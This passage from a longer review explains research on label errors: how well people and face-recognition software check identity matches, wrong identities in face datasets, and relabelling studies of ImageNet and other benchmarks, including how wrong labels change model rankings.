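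The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest band and 21% of those from the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the matched pairs. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest. The software rates two strangers who pass a strict threshold as very similar, and evidently they often look alike to people too.

So the better the software, the harder its remaining mistakes are to spot. Operators still have reason to keep the threshold strict, because reviewers end up missing fewer false matches in total. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold of one in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who missed 8.5% of them would miss about 85. A threshold of one in 100,000 would produce about 10 false matches, and reviewers who missed 21% of them would miss about 2.

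The 67% figure is more worrying for everyday use because impostors are rare. At that rate, reviewers would stop about 330 of every 1,000 honest travellers the software had passed.

That is almost certainly too pessimistic. Edakoth and colleagues chose the matched pairs with the lowest scores that still passed every threshold, so these were hard too. Nine of the twelve pairs were mismatched, which may have taught volunteers to expect "different", and the analysis counted "not sure" as "different". The four sets of questions also shared most of their matched pairs, so the 67% comes from only six pairs of photographs. In other ways the test was too easy, because every photograph was sharp, frontal and evenly lit, and a real database holds far more people, so it contains closer look-alikes.

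The result also supports human review. Untrained people caught about 80% of the hardest false matches, all of which the software had by definition missed. How well they detected these errors depended on which system had made them. In the strictest band, d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across four systems of similar accuracy. An agency that plans to rely on human review could reasonably prefer the system whose errors people detect most easily.

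Reviewing the results of a database search is harder than checking a single pair. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on this task with real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's own earlier passport photograph, typically six to ten years old. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant was absent.

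| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

As in the Sydney tests, experience made no visible difference, even though the officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work. Individual passport staff scored between 20% and 85%. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, they missed the applicant about as often as everyone else did, which suggests that their skill lies in seeing differences between faces.

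In a benchmark test, the same software had put the right person among its top eight in about 90% of searches. White and colleagues suggest halving such scores to estimate what the software and an officer achieve together. This rule is crude because the result depends on how often the applicant is really in the list. They cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people overlook rare targets more often, so officers at work might miss more than they did in this study. The software has improved greatly since 2015, but a better search also finds closer look-alikes. Closer look-alikes may explain why participants did better with non-Caucasian applicants, the reverse of what most studies of own-race bias find. White and colleagues point out that about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more look-alikes to choose from for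 Caucasian applicants.

### Reviewers who know the software's answer

Reviewers at work often see the software's result before they decide. When a system is almost always right, the best policy is to agree with it almost always, but people agree with it less often than that, even when researchers tell them how accurate it is.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched. Participants judged each pair without help, then again with the answer from a research system that was right on all 160. The researchers told them the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Copying its answers would have given a perfect score, but none of the 110 participants got one. The software's help made them more accurate, but they kept overruling it. Some may have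 felt that copying defeated the purpose of the exercise, though a reviewer at work could easily feel the same.

The way the software presented its result affected their bias. About half of the participants saw a similarity score and the rest saw only "match" or "mismatch". Sensitivity rose equally in both groups. But people who saw only the verdict leaned further towards "match", which increases the risk of missing impostors, and they gained as much confidence on borderline pairs as on clear ones. The score shifted people's judgments less when it was close to the threshold. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, also tested adding a similarity score to the verdict. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point overall, and not at all on the pairs that the software had got wrong.

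Low trust partly explains why people overrule good advice. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people matched faces first alone and then with help from a system that was right on 95% of pairs. The researchers had reversed a few of the real system's closest decisions so that there would be errors to catch. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with help. People who said they trusted the system gained a median of 10 points and the others gained 6.25, but both groups ended below 95%. Participants knew the system's accuracy before they began using it, and 79% predicted that they would score below it, while only 12 of the 160 expected to exceed it.

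Trust in the software for the specific task seems to matter more than general trust in AI. Carragher and colleagues found that people gained more from the software if they rated their trust in it above their confidence in themselves. Mueller and colleagues asked more general questions about trust in AI, and the answers didn't predict who gained. Confidence in one's own ability is also a poor reason to overrule the software, since Carragher and colleagues found no significant relation between that confidence and accuracy.

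Time pressure makes people rely more on the software. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer from a system that was right on 92.3% of pairs, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. They improved most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, mainly because they had more mistakes to correct.

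Because each participant gave an answer first, this design also shows how people treat good and bad advice. The published counts imply that participants switched about half the time when they were wrong and the software was right, and about 40% of the time when they were right and the software was wrong. So they could barely tell good advice from bad. Whether they switched depended mostly on how sure they had been. They switched on about 30% of the answers they had called guesses and 7% of those they had called definite, and these rates were almost the same whether the software was right or wrong. Hua and colleagues expected time pressure to make people accept more of the software's errors and found no significant effect, but there were only two such errors at each viewing time.

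Kokje and colleagues report that participants who received wrong advice scored below the average of people who received none. That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because software tends to fail on difficult pairs, and people might have done badly on those pairs without advice. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting each person's answers before and after the advice, and they still found a substantial loss of accuracy.

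### What people can add

A few people improve on the software. In the experiment by Carragher and colleagues, a small number of participants scored 100% in the half of the test where they had the system's help, so they must have corrected both of the errors it made there. Kokje and colleagues used an openly available system that was right on about 93% of pairs. Between 30 and 40 of their 94 participants beat it in each condition with advice, but 30 also beat it without advice. Some people were either better at the task than this system or lucky over 48 pairs, so beating it with advice does not show that a person and the software worked well together. On average, the participants with advice did not beat the software.

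Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily make labels more accurate. When Mueller and colleagues tested their face pairs on 30 people, the share who answered correctly ranged from 97% on the easiest pair to 23% on the hardest. If five reviewers each have a 23% chance of being right, their majority vote is wrong about 92% of the time. Average ratings from separate groups of people had correlations of around 0.9 with each other, but only about 0.5 with the software's similarity scores on matched pairs. The software's scores therefore add information that ratings from another ten people would not.

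The best way to combine human and software judgments seems to be for the person to rate the pair of faces without seeing the software's score, and for a formula to then combine the two numbers. Carragher and colleagues cite earlier work, including the 2018 comparison of examiners and algorithms by Phillips and colleagues, as evidence that this can produce large gains. Hua and colleagues say that such combinations have beaten both the people and the software alone.

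Signal detection theory gives the conditions under which averaging works. Put both judges' ratings on scales with the same amount of random variation, and suppose their errors are independent. If the person's sensitivity is *p* and the software's is *s*, then

sensitivity of the plain average = (*p* + *s*) / √2.

This is greater than *s* only if *p* is more than about 41% of *s*. For example, a person with a d′ of 1.8, the level in the loosest band of the 801-reviewer study, would be right about 82% of the time if they had no bias toward either answer. Averaging this person with software that has a d′ of 4 would raise the software's accuracy from 97.7% to 98.0%. But if the software errs only once in 1,000 pairs (a d′ of about 6.2), averaging in the same person would raise the error rate from 0.10% to 0.24%.

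Weighting each judge in proportion to sensitivity avoids this loss. The combined sensitivity is then √(*p*² + *s*²), which is always higher than that of the better judge, and the error rate in the last example falls to about 0.06%. Even a much weaker judge can therefore improve the result if given a small weight, but human review usually gives the weaker judge a veto. The benefit shrinks if the person and the software tend to be wrong about the same pairs.

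### When the annotator and the software disagree

Researchers can also use software to find mistakes in people's labels, by checking where the two disagree. Suppose an annotator marks 1,000 pairs as "same" or "different" and errs on 10% of them, the software errs on 1%, and their errors are independent. Only the annotator is wrong on 99 pairs (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.99), and only the software is wrong on 9 (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.90). They disagree on these 108 pairs, and the annotator is wrong on 99 of them, or 92%.

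Rechecking 108 pairs is much cheaper than rechecking 1,000, and it finds nearly all of the annotator's 100 mistakes. What it can't find is the pair on which both were wrong and so agreed. With independent errors there is about one such pair. If the errors tend to coincide, there are more:

| Pairs that both get wrong | Disagreements | Annotator wrong in | Errors left after a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
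| 1 (independent errors) | 108 | 99 (92%) | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 95 (95%) | 5 |
| 10 (all of the software's errors) | 90 | 90 (100%) | 10 |

The annotator's accuracy is the same in every row, and so is the software's. As they share more errors, the software is right in a larger proportion of the disagreements, and the review leaves more wrong labels uncorrected. A team that finds the software right in every disagreement might conclude that it makes no mistakes, when in fact the annotator made all the same mistakes.

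In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) at the California Institute of Technology set out to test commercial face recognition services without labelling any photographs by hand. Their program searches the web for recent pictures of each person on a list of names. Many of the pictures show somebody else, so the program has to work out which faces belong to the named person.

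The program does this with the services' own similarity scores. For each name, the scores for every pair of faces form a table, with a row and a column for each face. Photographs of the same person score highly with each other, so they form a block of high values. The table's leading eigenvector has values near 1 for faces in the largest block and near 0 for the rest, and its eigenvalue is roughly the number of faces in that block. The program keeps a name only if exactly one eigenvalue exceeds 4, meaning there is one sizeable group of similar faces. It assumes that this group shows the named person, and decides whether each face belongs by a majority vote across five services.

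To check the program, one of the researchers also hand-labelled the faces for 80 celebrities and 2,755 Olympic athletes, which took 200 hours, or about 12 seconds per image. The annotator saw all the faces for a name together and could look up captions and web pages when in doubt, which is much easier than judging two isolated photographs.

The annotator and the program disagreed on about 600 faces. Two people reviewed all of these and revised the hand label for about 510 (85%), roughly 500 of them athletes and 10 celebrities. If the reviewers were right each time, the annotator had made between five and six times as many mistakes on these faces as the program. Yet the annotator wasn't careless, since 510 is only about 2% of the roughly 25,000 labels the program had assigned.

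These figures are approximate. A breakdown elsewhere in the paper shows 376 disagreements among about 18,600 faces, which matches neither the 600 before the review nor the roughly 90 that should have remained after it. Knott and colleagues also don't report hiding from the reviewers which label came from the program. Reviewers who knew might have favoured the program's label, as participants in the experiments on software advice favoured the software's answers.

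Knott and colleagues estimate that over 98% of the athlete labels and over 99.5% of the celebrity labels are now correct. The review can't fully support these estimates, because it could not reveal errors that the annotator and the program shared, and such errors are likely. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Carragher and Hancock in which people's accuracy on a pair correlated with a network's similarity score, so people and software tended to fail on the same pairs. In the Caltech test, goggles, odd angles and grimaces would have made faces harder for both to match. The researchers acknowledge that the annotator, who lives in Europe, may have made more mistakes with Asian faces. Two of the most accurate services also had markedly higher error rates for Asian women among the celebrities. Shared mistakes may therefore be most common in the group for which the test was meant to detect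 bias.

The program also gave no label when it couldn't find a single clear group, so the review had nothing to compare with the hand labels for those faces. In the published breakdown, this applies to about 37,700 of 54,700 athlete faces, probably including many of the hardest ones. To estimate the errors that remain, someone would have to check a sample of the faces where the labels agreed, and of those the program left unlabelled, against better evidence such as identity documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the best-known tests of face recognition software, uses such documents together with trained officials.

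### Wrong identities in public face datasets

Most public face datasets began with a web search for each person's name, followed by some cleaning. Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, reviewed two of the best known, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and CelebA, to select photographs for a fair test. They found that one label, "Zoe Lister", covered two actresses, Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones. Another label was the name of a fictional character, and a third was the name of a band. Some people appeared under two spellings of their name. The datasets also often contained several copies of the same photograph with different cropping or contrast, which makes them trivial to match.

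These errors make a test penalise correct answers. When a dataset splits one person across two labels, the test counts a correct match between the two sets of photographs as a false match. When one label covers two people, the test counts correctly telling them apart as a missed match.

Dooley and colleagues found that when one person's photos were split between labels because of spelling, the name was almost always non-Western. For example, one label called the footballer Mesut Özil "Mesut Zil". A researcher who used these labels to compare accuracy across ethnic groups could mistake a spelling problem for a weakness in the software. Dooley and colleagues don't give an overall error rate for either dataset, so the size of this effect is unknown.

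Paying ordinary people to recheck the faces would not be a good remedy, because they would probably add errors to the labels, and more for some groups than for others. Dooley and colleagues showed 545 non-experts pairs of faces from their cleaned collection, and the non-experts were right on 78.9%. Two commercial services scored above 97% on the same questions. The non-experts' accuracy was 83.1% on faces of lighter-skinned men and 73.4% on faces of darker-skinned women.

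Training sets have the same faults. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, looked for people from LFW in MS1MV2, a large training set of celebrity photographs. For each of 12,000 LFW images, software picked out the two most similar training images, and annotators marked each of the 24,000 pairs as the same person or not. They traced 2,009 people in LFW to 2,195 folders in the training set, where each folder is supposed to hold one person. Most of the extra folders came from splitting one person's photographs between folders, as with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who had three.

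When one person's photographs are split between folders, the network learns to treat them as different people. Wu and colleagues merged the split folders they had found and retrained six recognition methods. Each method's average accuracy across LFW and two harder tests built from the same people rose by 0.05 to 0.12 percentage points. The gains were small, but merging affected only a small part of the training set, and these methods already scored about 96%.

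Wu and colleagues found errors by both the annotators and the software when they re-examined pairs of images on which the two disagreed. They checked 183 pairs that the software had scored as very similar but the annotators had marked as different people, as well as pairs with low scores that the annotators had marked as the same person. In the published examples of both kinds, each pair shows one person, so the annotators were wrong about the high-scoring pairs and the software was wrong about the low-scoring ones, where the lighting differed or something covered part of the face. Automatically siding with the software would have replaced some correct labels with wrong ones.

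### Repairing labels with the software under test

Software is often more accurate than human reviewers, which is a reason to let it correct the labels without a human check. This becomes a problem when researchers then use those labels to score the same software.

*Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the organisers of a competition used the entries to correct its labels. Entrants had to find faces in photographs from a distant outdoor camera and identify those of students on a list. Annotators had been unable to name about half of the faces, and the organisers knew that some faces marked "unknown" belonged to listed students. They were short of time, so if all three competing recognition systems gave an unknown face the same name, that name became its label. This changed 2,676 labels in the test set, and the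 organisers then scored the entries again.

Every system scored higher with the new labels. At 1,000 false identifications, the two leading systems recognised about a fifth of the known faces under the old labels and about half under the new ones. The ranking also changed, and one system did considerably better than before when few false identifications were allowed.

Most of the new labels were probably right. The organisers checked about 100 similar changes in a separate validation set and found one mistake. Part of the rise was therefore a correction, because systems had previously been penalised for correctly naming an "unknown" student. But even if every new label were right, the new test would still overstate the systems' accuracy. A label changed only if all three systems already agreed on the name, so each system's answer matched all 2,676 added labels. If only one system had recognised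 a student, the face stayed "unknown" and the correct answer still counted as an error. Günther and colleagues acknowledged that some labels were certainly wrong and planned to have a person decide on each proposed change.

The Caltech method is more circular, since all of its labels come from the services it tests. Because five services vote on each label, one service's peculiar mistakes seldom decide it. But if most of them make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the label, and a service that gets the face right is marked wrong. Dropping names without one clear group of faces also removes difficult cases, and Knott and colleagues say their method slightly underestimates error rates for this reason.

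The researchers support the method by showing that it gives nearly the same accuracy curves as the hand labels. This is encouraging, particularly because it ranks the services in much the same way. But the researchers had reviewed cases where the hand labels disagreed with the program and revised the labels they judged wrong, so the two sets of labels are not independent. One safeguard would be to leave each service out of the vote that labels the faces for its own test. Its mistakes would then not affect those labels, but it would still benefit when the other four services made the same mistakes.

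### The same people in training and test sets

A score can be too high even when every label is right. Face recognition software has to work on people it has never encountered, so a fair test uses people who are not in the training set. Wu and colleagues found that 2,009 of the people in the LFW test, or 47%, also appeared in the MS1MV2 training set. For 384 of the test images, the training set contained the same photograph or a near-copy. The overlap arose by accident because different teams had collected the two sets from the web and both included many of the same celebrities.

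To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues trained six methods on versions of MS1MV2 with and without the people from LFW. They removed other people from the version with overlap to keep the sizes comparable. With the split folders merged, all six methods scored 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points higher on average across the three LFW tests when the training set included the test subjects.

The smallest of these differences could easily be chance, and the comparison mixes two effects. The researchers had merged split folders only for people who also appear in LFW, so the version with overlap also had cleaner labels. When they left the splits in place, four of the six methods scored slightly lower with the overlap than without it. Label errors and overlap can therefore mask each other's effects, and cleaning the training labels without removing the test subjects may make the published score less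 trustworthy.

A bias of a tenth of a point would hardly matter to someone deciding whether the software works, but it matters more to researchers comparing methods. When Wu and colleagues trained the six methods under identical conditions, the methods differed by only 0.17 points on average across five standard tests.

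## Wrong labels in image and text test sets

ImageNet, the best-known test of general image recognition, began with web searches for the names of things, just as most public face datasets began with searches for people's names. The commonly used version has 1,000 categories and more than a million images. Researchers score models on its validation set of 50,000 images because the labels of the official test set are not public. A model's accuracy is the share of these images for which its first choice of category matches the label. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), this accuracy is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and most researchers still calculate it with the original labels from 2012, about 12% of which are wrong.

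### How ImageNet got its labels

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's images got their proposed labels. ImageNet's makers took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They entered each category's name and synonyms into several search engines, in several languages, and also ran searches with the parent category added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"). Each image's proposed label was the category they had been searching for when they found it.

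Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked these proposals. Each worker saw the description of one category and a grid of images, and selected every image that contained an object of that category. The instructions were to ignore clutter and anything that partly hid the object. Several workers saw each grid, and an image entered ImageNet only if enough of them had selected it. The number of workers depended on the category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that a good consensus might take five workers for Burmese cats and far fewer for cats.

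The makers also checked a sample of mammal and vehicle categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were right. This is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 12%, probably in part because an image can seem to fit the category it was given until someone considers the other 999 categories.

The workers who checked ImageNet's labels never saw the other categories, so they could not compare them. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a school bus labeled "passenger car" and a feather boa labeled "quill". Both labels look reasonable to someone who doesn't know that ImageNet has separate categories for school buses and feather boas. The problem is worse for dog breeds, because ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who can't tell them apart will accept most terriers as whichever breed the page asks about. If the search engine returned the wrong breed,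 these workers were unlikely to reject the image, and adding more workers who couldn't tell the breeds apart would not have helped.

Tsipras and colleagues tested which labels workers would accept for 10,000 validation images. They collected plausible alternative labels for each image and asked new workers the original question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's own. They often accepted as many as ten labels for an image even when they saw only one object in it. Other workers, who saw the candidate labels side by side and had to pick one per object, chose far fewer. Much of the confusion therefore came from asking about each label separately.

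The instruction to ignore clutter also led to some images being labelled with a secondary object. More than a fifth of the 10,000 images contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories, and in nearly a third of those, most workers thought the main object was something other than the label. A photograph labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) may mostly show a military uniform, which is also a category. A model that answers "military uniform" is marked wrong even though it has described the picture correctly.

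Some categories are also near-duplicates. ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". Even the Wikipedia links that workers received for "laptop" and "notebook" overlapped. For several easily confused pairs, no model that Tsipras and colleagues tested did much better than chance at telling them apart.

### Using a model to find suspect labels

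Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, and some test sets have millions of items. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore used models to pick out suspect labels in ten popular datasets, six of images, three of text and one of sounds. Their method, confident learning, works like this:

1. A model estimates, for every item, the probability of each category. It must not have trained on that item's label, or it might simply repeat it.
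2. For each category, the researchers average the model's probability for that category over all items that carry its label. This average is the category's threshold. It might be 0.9 for zebras and 0.6 for mushrooms.
3. They count the items whose probability for some other category reaches that category's threshold. An image labelled "zebra" with a probability of 0.7 for "mushroom" counts as a likely mushroom. Separate thresholds matter because a model may be hesitant about all mushrooms, and a single high threshold would then miss the mislabelled ones. After some rescaling, the counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
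4. They flag that number of items, starting with those where the model most strongly favours another category over the given label.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, though in the two largest datasets they checked only a random sample of the flagged items. They saw typical examples of the given category and of the model's alternative, and answered whether the item showed the first, the second, both or neither. This took about five seconds per image. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

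In ImageNet's validation set, the model flagged 5,440 labels and the workers rejected 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the whole set. The error rate across the ten datasets averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (doodles from an online game). On average the workers upheld about half of the flagged labels, so the model's disagreement alone would have been a poor reason to change a label.

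"Error" here covers more than wrong labels. For 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, a majority of workers preferred the model's category to the given label. For 597, a majority saw both categories in the picture, so the label was incomplete but not wrong. For 293, a majority saw neither category, and for 598, no answer had a majority.

The 3.3% is a lower bound, since the workers saw only what the models had flagged. To find out how many errors this missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet category. The experts spent 67 seconds per image on average, looked up unfamiliar categories, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, so Northcutt and colleagues conclude that closer to 20% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong.

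But the experts had answered "both" in more than half of those unflagged cases. Their figures imply that about 9% of the validation labels are wrong, counting only those the experts rejected outright.

### Repeating the human check

The workers who checked the flagged labels can be wrong too. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, recruited new workers to repeat the check on nine of the ten datasets, leaving out the sound dataset for technical reasons. They used the same question, pay, selection rules and number of workers per item (five). They measured how well the original and new majority votes agreed on whether the given label was right, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

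They also ran a pilot with better-qualified workers, who had Mechanical Turk's "masters" status, a 90% approval rate and at least 100,000 completed tasks. Two panels of five judged about 100 items from each dataset.

| Dataset | Error rate found by Northcutt and colleagues | Alpha between votes, ordinary workers | Alpha between votes, qualified workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 1.09% | 0.08 | 0.31 |
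| Amazon Reviews | 3.90% | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 0.54% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 10.12% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 5.85% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet | 5.83% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 1.54% | 0.58 | 0.76 |

For the three text datasets, agreement between ordinary workers' votes was statistically indistinguishable from chance. On the flagged film reviews, the two votes matched 59% of the time, compared with 56% expected by chance. Individual workers had barely agreed with each other, and taking the majority vote of five didn't help.

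These votes don't show which film reviews have the wrong label, which makes the list of corrected text labels less reliable. The count of wrong labels in IMDB is also doubtful. If every worker had picked the given label half of the time without reading the review, about half of the flagged labels would have been voted down, and 55% actually were. The average error rate across the ten datasets hardly depends on these votes, since it would be 3.6% without the three text datasets.

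The meaning of a wrong label also depends on where the label came from. IMDB labels come from the reviewers' own scores, not from annotators reading the reviews. A review is positive if its writer gave the film at least 7 out of 10, and negative if the score was 4 or lower. A 20news label is the newsgroup where someone posted the message. When workers reject one of these labels, they are saying that the text doesn't read like its score or newsgroup. That may be true of a review even if its writer liked the film.

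Wong and colleagues' result is weak evidence about the reliability of the benchmarks as a whole because, as they point out, the flagged items are a small and unusually difficult part of each one. The result also doesn't refute the overall figure for ImageNet, since a total can be about right even when many of the individual verdicts would change on a second vote. On the flagged images that both groups reviewed, Northcutt's experts rejected 41% of the labels and the ordinary workers rejected 42%.

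The qualified workers did better on every dataset, though the gain on ImageNet was negligible. Part of the improvement may come from the study's design. Wong and colleagues compared two qualified panels that worked under the same conditions. For ordinary workers, they compared a new vote with one from about a year earlier, whose voters had seen example images that the team could not obtain. Comparing two new panels of ordinary workers would have been fairer.

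### Relabelling ImageNet

Several teams have relabelled some or all of ImageNet's validation set, which gives better evidence than a quick vote on flagged images. Beyer and colleagues had six models propose labels for each image and kept the original label where all six agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five people judged up to eight proposed labels side by side. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The remaining 3,163 images had no acceptable label.

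Beyer and colleagues used these labels to examine images where a model disagreed with the original label and only one of the two was right by the new labels. The original label was usually right in disagreements with early models, but the best models of 2020 were right more often than the original labels. Gains on the original labels had also become less meaningful. Among the weaker half of the models, each point gained on the original labels went with a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) reviewed the remaining mistakes of top models and concluded that roughly half were not actually mistakes.

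The most thorough attempt so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues released in August 2026. Seven annotators trained by the team worked through groups of related categories, wrote down working definitions, looked up species, and drew a box around each object that stood out at first glance. They could see suggestions from models. The team had expected to write the guidelines only once, but questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team first required annotators to box every visible object, but dropped this rule because the labels came to depend on how long each person searched for tiny things in the background.

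In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8% show objects from none of the 1,000 categories. The annotators were not experts on animals, and the paper acknowledges that the models' suggestions may have swayed them. The suggestions also caught mistakes. On difficult images, annotators adopted a model's answer or added it to their own about half of the time.

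Two careful relabellings of the same ImageNet images, ReImageNet and one from 2020, still disagree a good deal. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares them on 48,912 images. The original label is wrong according to both for 3,008 images, according to ReImageNet alone for 2,402, and according to the 2020 labels alone for 4,448. The two relabellings agree on 86% of the images, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.39. Roughly a tenth of ImageNet's labels seem to be wrong, but it is much less certain which ones.

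### Test sets made of images that models fail

The best models now match more than 90% of ImageNet's original labels, so researchers have built harder tests, often by keeping only images that existing models get wrong. A November 2026 study by Guo found that this method also collects mislabeled images. It can't separate them from hard images, because a model's answer can differ from the label in both cases.

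Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet over the validation set and treated the ReImageNet labels as correct. By that standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that one standard network (ResNet-50) gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers get wrong. These figures imply that a wrongly labelled image had about a 21% chance of being misclassified by all 66, compared with less than 2% for a correctly labelled one. Only 11% of the 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind that someone building a hard test would want.

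About half of the 10,980 images in ImageNet-Hard, one published test of this kind, come from ImageNet. Guo matched most of these to their originals and found that 32% of those with a clear verdict have no correct label among the answers the test accepts. ImageNet-Hard's makers had already removed 2,280 debatable images and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty.

Nobody had relabelled the other half, which includes sketches and photographs from other collections, so Guo asked a volunteer to judge 200 of those images and 200 from ImageNet-A, another hard test. Unusually, Guo also tested the volunteer by including 30 ImageNet images on which both relabellings agree, 15 with correct labels and 15 with wrong ones.

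The volunteer gave a definite answer for 29 of the 30 and was right on 25, or 86%. The volunteer accepted 4 of 14 wrong labels (29%) and never rejected a correct one. Guo had also repeated 20 items, and the two answers matched on all 12 that received a definite answer both times, so repetition alone would not have revealed any mistakes.

The volunteer rejected 41% of the labels in the other half of ImageNet-Hard, excluding images marked "unclear". Correcting for wrong labels the volunteer missed raises the estimate to 57%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90% because the miss rate was estimated from only 14 images. For ImageNet-A, the figure was 10% before correction and 14% after, similar to ImageNet itself. After the filtering for ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of single objects, which may have removed many of the wrong labels.

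Guo also had two AI systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the labels, and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. This method identified about two thirds of the wrong labels the volunteer had found in the other half of ImageNet-Hard, but only 1 of the 14 in ImageNet-A.

### When wrong labels change a ranking

If wrong labels are independent of the models' mistakes, the formula for measured accuracy implies that they lower every good model's score but don't change how the models rank. The ranking can change when some models predict more of the wrong labels than others.

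Northcutt and colleagues tested whether correcting label errors changes the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels across the whole validation set left the ranking largely unchanged, but on the 1,428 images with a clear replacement label, it nearly reversed the ranking. On these images, NASNet-large, a big network, fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. ResNet-18 matched 82% of the corrected labels and NASNet-large 66%, mostly because NASNet-large gave the wrong original label for 20% of the images and ResNet-18 for only 7%.

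The two results are compatible because the corrected images are such a small part of the test. Let *w* be their share, *g* the smaller model's lead on them, and *h* the bigger model's lead on all the other images. After correction, the smaller model ranks higher only if

*w·g* > (1 − *w*)·*h*.

Here *w* is 2.9% and *g* is 16 points, so ResNet-18 would overtake NASNet only if NASNet led by less than half a point on the remaining images. If a fifth of the images had such errors, NASNet would need a lead of more than four points on the rest to stay ahead.

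Northcutt and colleagues make a similar argument by removing correctly labelled images until those with corrected labels form a larger share of the test. They report that ResNet-18 outperforms the larger ResNet-50 once that share reaches 9%. Given the scores in their table, this requires ResNet-50 to lead by no more than about 1.5 points on the remaining images. That lead seems too small for these two networks, so the 9% figure deserves some caution. Their similar result for CIFAR-10 depends on only 18 corrected images.

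It is also unclear how far the reversal reflects the models' quality. Workers could replace a label only with the category that the flagging model, a ResNet-50, had proposed. The corrected set therefore leaves out wrong labels that this network would have repeated, and it may favour networks that behave similarly. Northcutt and colleagues don't claim to know why the big models did worse.

Beyer and colleagues give more direct evidence that models learn patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet categories too. A model that named one of the visible objects at random would match the label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. "Desktop computer" is no more correct than the other answers, so these models must have learned which kinds of picture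 tend to have that label.

This kind of learning matters most in comparisons between models with different training. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the same 48,114 images with the old labels and the new, accepting any category that the annotators had found in the picture. EVA-02, the best of the models trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 0.05 points higher with the new labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 5.1 points higher, which narrowed EVA-02's lead over it from 18.8 points to 13.7. Some rankings also changed: EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, led SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text, by 1.3 points on the old labels but trailed it by 0.2 on the new ones.

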